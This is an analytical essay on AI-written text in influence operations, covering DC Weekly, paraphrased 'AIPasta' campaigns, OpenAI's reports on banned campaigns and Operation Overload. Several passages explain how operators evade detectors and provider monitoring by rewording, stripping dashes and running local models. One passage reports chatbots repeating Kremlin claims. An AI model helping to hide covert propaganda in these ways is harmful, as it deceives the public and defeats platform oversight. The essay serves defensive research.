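If people expect the web to be full of machine-written errors, they may start to doubt accurate pages too. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed American adults and found that most believed they were encountering false information more often as AI text spread. 83% also believed that individual writing styles were disappearing, although the researchers found no significant change when they measured style. The answers show that people are worried, but they can't establish that trust has declined, because the researchers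 didn't ask how far respondents trusted any particular page and had no earlier results for comparison.

Labeling AI-written articles might help readers decide which ones to doubt, but newspapers almost never disclose AI authorship. In a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans said they would be less confident in a news article if they knew AI had written it. Without disclosure, a worried reader can either ignore the problem or distrust articles in general.

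The doubt also affects writers. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Even if they clear the author, many people will have heard only the accusation.

### Pollution or a change in context

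NewsGuard and Pangram describe machine text as pollution, which suggests that somebody should filter it out. So and Long (2026) disagree in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, arguing that a text does good or harm depending on who makes it, who uses it and why, so its origin is a poor reason to remove it. They think the deeper problem is that fluent prose is no longer a rough sign of care and competence, and they want institutions to invest in better judgment.

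*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), an earlier essay to which So and Long also contributed, argues that slop meets a demand for more content than people can supply. This explanation fits entertaining videos better than it fits the 32 sites that exist to sell links. Demand for a recipe also doesn't explain why one owner needs thousands of pages about eggs. A single page like that is harmless, but large numbers of them can push better pages down the search results, an accumulated harm that the word "pollution" describes quite well.

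So and Long's case against detectors is partly dated. They cite false-positive rates above 60% for people writing in a second language, but the best current products make far fewer mistakes on unedited output. They also cite a study in which accuracy fell to 22% on lightly edited text, and edited text is still hard to detect. Their main objection would apply even to a perfect detector, because a filter for machine text would remove the hospital's accurate measles leaflet and keep a false article that a person had typed.

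Better judgment takes time, however, and overloaded institutions have little. A detector can narrow a million pages to a few thousand that deserve attention with little effort, provided that someone then checks what those pages say and who runs them. NewsGuard works roughly this way, since it lists a site only if the site also hides its use of AI and lacks proper supervision. A farm that hired a competent editor would no longer qualify for the list, and NewsGuard would have to judge it by the accuracy of its articles.

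## Editing compared with volume in real campaigns

An operation with a fixed number of staff has to choose between improving its articles and publishing more of them. Real campaigns show what operators chose and how many people they reached, but none cleanly compares edited with unedited text. Researchers know most about DC Weekly, a fake American news site that switched from copying articles to having a model rewrite them.

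### DC Weekly

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian influence operation. The site used an off-the-shelf publishing template and invented journalists. Most of its articles were news taken from other outlets, which helped it pass as a real publication. The operators placed more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories among these articles, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts.

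Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected almost everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories word for word, changing at most the name of the source. They took them largely from the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published the same day by other outlets, mainly Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of the change included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

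Other leftover notes showed what the operators had asked for. One described the article as critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical towards NATO and the US government. Another described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light. The operators also had the model score possible source articles. It gave a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the American tax authority 75 for importance, so it probably helped to choose stories as well as rewrite them. Nobody had deleted these notes, so at least some of the site's text was raw output.

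After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier part of the earlier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have made the increase look larger. They couldn't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time.

They also measured variety, using software that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates the share *pᵢ* of each topic in an article:

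entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and the researchers concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. However, they averaged the entropy of individual articles, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0. The rise shows that articles mixed more topics on average. The longer list of source outlets is better evidence of wider coverage. The operators had previously needed articles that were already slanted, but now they could take a neutral article from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant.

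The subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine, but the increases could still be a side effect of using different sources.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 Americans. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible, with a difference of 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale and a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

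This survey compared copied human writing with machine rewrites of human writing, so it doesn't show whether correcting the rewrites by hand would have made them more persuasive. The operators seem to have saved their own effort for the few invented stories, such as the one about the yachts, and used the rest of the site to make it look real. A campaign can therefore combine careful work with bulk text that only has to persuade readers that the site is real.

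Exposure did not stop the operation for long. In the following months, sites using the same methods appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.

### One false message in many wordings

Social media campaigns have long had many accounts post the same message, a tactic researchers call *CopyPasta*. Identical posts are easy for platforms to find and for readers to recognise. A language model can reword the message for each account at almost no cost. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this *AIPasta* in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*.

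Researchers took copied tweets from two American campaigns, #StopTheSteal, about the 2020 election, and #Plandemic, about Covid-19. They instructed GPT-3.5 to reword each tweet ten times, keeping the meaning and length but reusing as few words as possible. The new versions used a vocabulary 44% more varied than that of the copies and were about 7% less similar in meaning.

In the experiment, 1,200 Americans saw a set of ten posts for each campaign. In the two repetition groups, seven of the ten carried the campaign's message, as identical copies in one group and in different wordings in the other. The control group saw other posts. The table gives the average differences in points on each question's scale. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

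| Outcome | Copies compared with control | Rewordings compared with control | Rewordings compared with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Perceived public agreement with the campaign's broader story | +1.20 | +1.73* | +0.53 |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.19* | −0.06 | +0.08 |

The last column shows no significant difference between the two tactics when they are compared directly, although the first two columns suggest that rewording works better. People who saw reworded posts thought that more of the public agreed with the false story, and unlike people who saw copies, they didn't become less willing to share it. The copies also raised perceived agreement, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants didn't find the reworded posts less pushy, and gave both kinds more than 5 out of 6 for how much the authors were trying to persuade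 them.

Reworded posts raised belief by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, and perceived agreement by 3.4 points more. In the control group, Republicans already rated the exact claims 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.0 for Democrats. Perceived agreement also rose more among people who knew little about the topic. These findings need repeating because the researchers hadn't planned the comparisons, and the margin of error for the difference in belief extended almost to zero.

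Five detectors did poorly on the #StopTheSteal tweets. Their accuracy, averaged over copied and reworded posts, ranged from 51% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of them, RoBERTa-MPU, correctly labelled 99% of the copies as human but caught only 5% of the rewordings. Perplexity did not separate the two kinds of tweet, because their scores covered almost the same range. All five detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and the test included no commercial product.

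A platform could look for repeated meaning instead of machine wording. Dash and colleagues found the original copies this way, linking tweets with a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. If rewording lowers similarity by only 7%, a slightly lower threshold, which the researchers didn't test, might still link many of the posts. It would also link more people who simply agree with one another.

Operators already use language models to vary their posts. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. One Indian influencer said that fact-checkers notice spam when captions lack variety, and that ChatGPT supplies more variety than a hired writer. The campaign used ChatGPT for rewording that would otherwise have needed a human editor, but still paid people to post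 the captions because their labour was cheap.

### How operations divide the work

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned for running covert campaigns. Its investigators can see the prompts and search the internet for the output, so they can often establish which parts of a campaign a model wrote. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several campaigns from late 2025, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute. OpenAI chose most of the campaign names below.

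| Operation | What the model did | What people did or copied | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (Argentina) | Wrote news items and comments, translated articles | Removed dashes, ran fake news pages | Single-digit reactions to most posts; some articles in regional news outlets |
| No Bell (Africa) | Wrote articles and posts | A manager edited drafts and gave feedback | About 3,000 followers for one page; articles on African news sites |
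| Fish Food (Russia) | Wrote batches of comments | Posted them from established accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Wrote promotional posts | Copied academic articles, built a "sovereignty index" | Few views for most posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels |
| Data Center Bandwagon, Tech and Tariffs (China) | Wrote short comments, made images | Planned fake personas and backup accounts | Little or no visible engagement |

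Most of the editing in these cases was very light. The operators had heard that long dashes give away machine text, so they asked for output without them or took them out afterwards. On one Ghanaian news site, removing the dashes left a garbled sentence. The manager in No Bell did more, sending edits and detailed feedback in Russian, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of the text changed.

No Bell's long articles often carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. His name appears on 53 articles, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. Editors on real news sites accepted his work, while the operation's own Facebook pages attracted few readers. The same happened in Argentina. The editing may not be why the sites accepted these articles. Godsin's invented doctorate may have helped more than the prose did. In Argentina, OpenAI couldn't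 confirm how the articles were submitted and accepted, and the garbled sentence suggests that at least one site did not read its article closely.

Of the 36 Burke Institute articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration policy carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Copying real scholarship gave the site well-written text with no editing and little need for a model, but anyone who searched for a sentence could find the original.

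### Who saw the posts

The clearest evidence on reach comes from Fish Food, a content operation linked to the Russian network Rybar. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, which came from an account with 827. The same model had written all the tweets at the same time. Six tweets are too few to separate the effects of wording, topic and audience, but follower count is a much simpler explanation for the gap than style.

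Posting in large volumes drew very little engagement. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. In a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the most popular video that OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had four views.

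OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale according to how far their material spreads. The two Chinese operations in the June report were in the lowest category. Fish Food reached the top of category 3, for material that spreads among several communities on several platforms. Despite their tiny social media followings, No Bell and Trolling Stone reached the low end of category 4, for material that breaks out into mainstream media. A single article placed in mainstream media can therefore raise a campaign's rating more than thousands of posts, although the scale doesn't measure how many people read the article or believed it.

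### Operation Overload

One Russian campaign sends its false stories to the people who check them. According to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, more than 800 organisations, many of them media outlets, received emails and social media mentions urging them to verify dubious claims about Ukraine, France and Germany. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates disinformation, concluded that the operators wanted to use up journalists' time and perhaps to spread their claims through the published fact-checks.

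The material consists largely of fake videos, screenshots and pictures. In its third report on the campaign, CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024. The fakes impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. In *AI-powered propaganda*, Debunk.org analysed 339 emails it had received and found that over half of the visual material was altered or AI-generated. Impersonation has become more common in Russian operations generally, rising 850% in a year according to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*.

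If a single email reaches 800 organisations and each spends ten minutes on it, they lose about 133 hours of work in total, whether or not any reader sees the claim. The email only has to look plausible enough to open, so the sender has little reason to polish it. But if the recipients recognise the sender's habits and delete the email within ten seconds, the total loss falls to about two hours.

In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers from Southeast Europe say they first took some of the emails for genuine enquiries. They then noticed that the messages were always in English and full of links and words like "shock" and "scandal". Once they had warned one another, they spent far less time on the emails. The lack of editing helped them here, because the repeated style let them recognise new messages at a glance. A model could easily vary the style, but the links and attachments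 would still look suspicious.

The choice of subject can matter more than the quality of the fakes. The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) attributes the campaign's later success to its attacks on the American aid agency, which was then at the centre of a political fight in Washington. CheckFirst advises journalists not to report on isolated fakes, and to explain the wider campaign whenever they mention one.

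### Finding the network

The operators' text was only one of several clues in these cases. In the June report, OpenAI connected the Tech and Tariffs accounts with a second group on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI's models had apparently written none of the second group's posts, so searching for the models' output would have missed them. But the second group repeatedly amplified the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. X independently suspended the accounts that quoted it, which dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

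Facebook's information about who runs a page was also useful. A page that posed as an Argentine news outlet had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A page called "Kenya Watchtower" had begun as "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operation had bought it. In Taiwan, Ethan Tu, who founded the online forum PTT, told Daepp and colleagues about accounts that argued on the forum while also arguing in English in the United States. Their translations were too quick and too good for an ordinary user, which was a new clue. Good machine translation had removed an older one, mistakes in converting mainland Chinese characters to Taiwanese ones.

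Advertising also leaves traces. The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026) describes how CheckFirst and journalists from seven countries examined advertising data from January to October 2026. They identified more than 180 disinformation sites that earned money through three platforms with links to Russia, and found that the operators used fake social media accounts to attract visitors. Sharing an advertising platform doesn't prove that two sites have the same owner, but it gives investigators a lead that rewording the text wouldn't remove.

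Finding a network doesn't guarantee that a platform will remove it. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports the researchers' complaint that X had taken minimal action against Operation Overload, while Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts.

Editing can still weaken investigations that match published posts to stored model output. OpenAI used this method, and removing a few dashes didn't prevent a match, though a thorough rewrite might have.

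### 200 edited articles or 20,000 raw ones

Suppose a campaign has 100 hours of labour. At half an hour each, its staff can edit 200 articles. If they only start the software and check that the posts go out, at 18 seconds each, they can publish 20,000. A simple formula compares the results:

people persuaded = articles × share that stay online × readers per article × persuasive effect

In Goldstein and colleagues' survey, GPT-3 articles had a persuasive effect of 19.1 percentage points. The effect was 22.0 points with edited prompts, which can stand in for edited text. If every article stays online and has ten readers, 20,000 raw articles persuade 38,200 people (20,000 × 10 × 0.191) and 200 edited articles persuade 440 (200 × 10 × 0.220).

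To reach as many readers in total as the raw articles, each edited article would need about 87 times as many readers as a raw one, after removals. Better survival alone is unlikely to achieve this, because even if every edited article stayed online, the platform would have to delete nearly 99% of the raw ones. Platforms also tend to remove accounts rather than single posts, so 200 edited articles on one suspended network would disappear together.

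The calculation assumes that 100 times as many articles get 100 times as many readers, which is inconsistent with the reach figures above. People have limited time, and posts from the same campaign compete with each other for it. Suppose instead that total readership is proportional to the number of articles raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 1, readership grows in proportion to volume, and if *a* is 0, extra articles bring no extra readers.

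| *a* | Readers of 20,000 articles compared with 200 | Extra reach that editing must bring to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as many | 87 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times as many | 8.7 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times as many | 2.7 times |
| 0 | The same | None; edited articles persuade 15% more people |

The answer depends far more on *a* than on the persuasive effect, and nobody has measured *a* for a real campaign. It probably varies with the channel. Search engines can send a few visitors to each of thousands of pages that target different keywords, so *a* may be fairly high for websites. *a* should be close to 0 for 400 accounts that all post about bay leaf tea to the same few followers.

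One edited article that reached 50,000 readers through a regional newspaper would match the reach of 5,000 unedited posts with ten readers each. A careful newspaper would presumably reject most unedited output, so editing the text before submitting it could be well worth the effort. Buying access to an account with 600,000 followers might reach as many people without any editing.

A campaign can also combine editing with volume. It could spend 90 hours on 180 edited articles and the remaining ten hours on 2,000 unedited ones to surround them, much as DC Weekly did with its invented stories.

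### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that people were exaggerating the danger of AI-generated misinformation. Daepp and colleagues group this work with other accounts that say technical limits restrict the use of fakes and demand for misinformation is already saturated. On this view, anyone who wants false stories can find plenty without a language model. Another 20,000 stories would mostly compete with existing ones for the same audience, which is the case where *a* is close to 0.

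Limited demand would also limit the benefits of editing. With the same audience, the difference between 19.1 and 22.0 points is about three more people persuaded per 100 readers. The difference would probably be smaller among people who seek out such stories because they already agree with them.

The interviews in Taiwan and India give the sceptics some support. Many interviewees had expected a wave of deceptive fakes in the 2024 elections but saw relatively few. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious. One consultant made an image of a candidate more cartoon-like because the audience cared about the message, not whether the picture was real. *Artificial Intelligence and the Escalation of Political Manipulation in South Asia* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) similarly finds that AI intensifies familiar kinds of propaganda more than it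 introduces new ones.

Daepp and colleagues disagree with the sceptics about the reason. They think fear of prosecution and of a ruined reputation held Indian creators back. They point out that sexual deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements faced the same technical limits but still spread widely, because their makers had less to lose. This is a good argument against technical explanations but a weaker one against saturated demand, since demand for sexual images is not evidence of demand for another article on Ukrainian corruption. Also, most of these examples are pictures, audio and video, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan.

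Some campaigns succeed even if people don't believe the posts. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared floods of posts before an election to an attack that overloads a website, because they crowd out other discussion. In another case, a mistranslated government alert warned of a missile when a satellite was passing over, and a burst of reworded posts followed, intended to shape how people understood the event. Jao, in *China's disinformation operations in Taiwan are changing with AI*, also attributes the threat to an operation's scale, speed and coordination rather than its fabricated content. In such a campaign, it hardly matters how persuasive each post is, and spending hours on editing would make the posts late.

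But flooding works only if the posts reach the people in the discussion. The Chinese unit with 50,000 posts had also tried to fill discussions, and most of its posts apparently got no response. Interviews with fact-checkers can't establish whether floods change what people talk about, or for how long.

False stories too dull to hold human readers can still reach people through chatbots. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers on contested topics. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The study deliberately looked for gaps in coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower. In those gaps,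 limited demand for false stories is not an obstacle, because the claims reach people who asked the chatbot for true information.

The low reach of the campaigns in OpenAI's reports may also be misleading, because the reports cover only campaigns that used the company's models and got caught. A successful campaign may be better at avoiding both. The Chinese user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which teams can run on their own computers. If an operation used such a model and rewrote its output by hand, OpenAI would have no prompts to read and no stored text to match.
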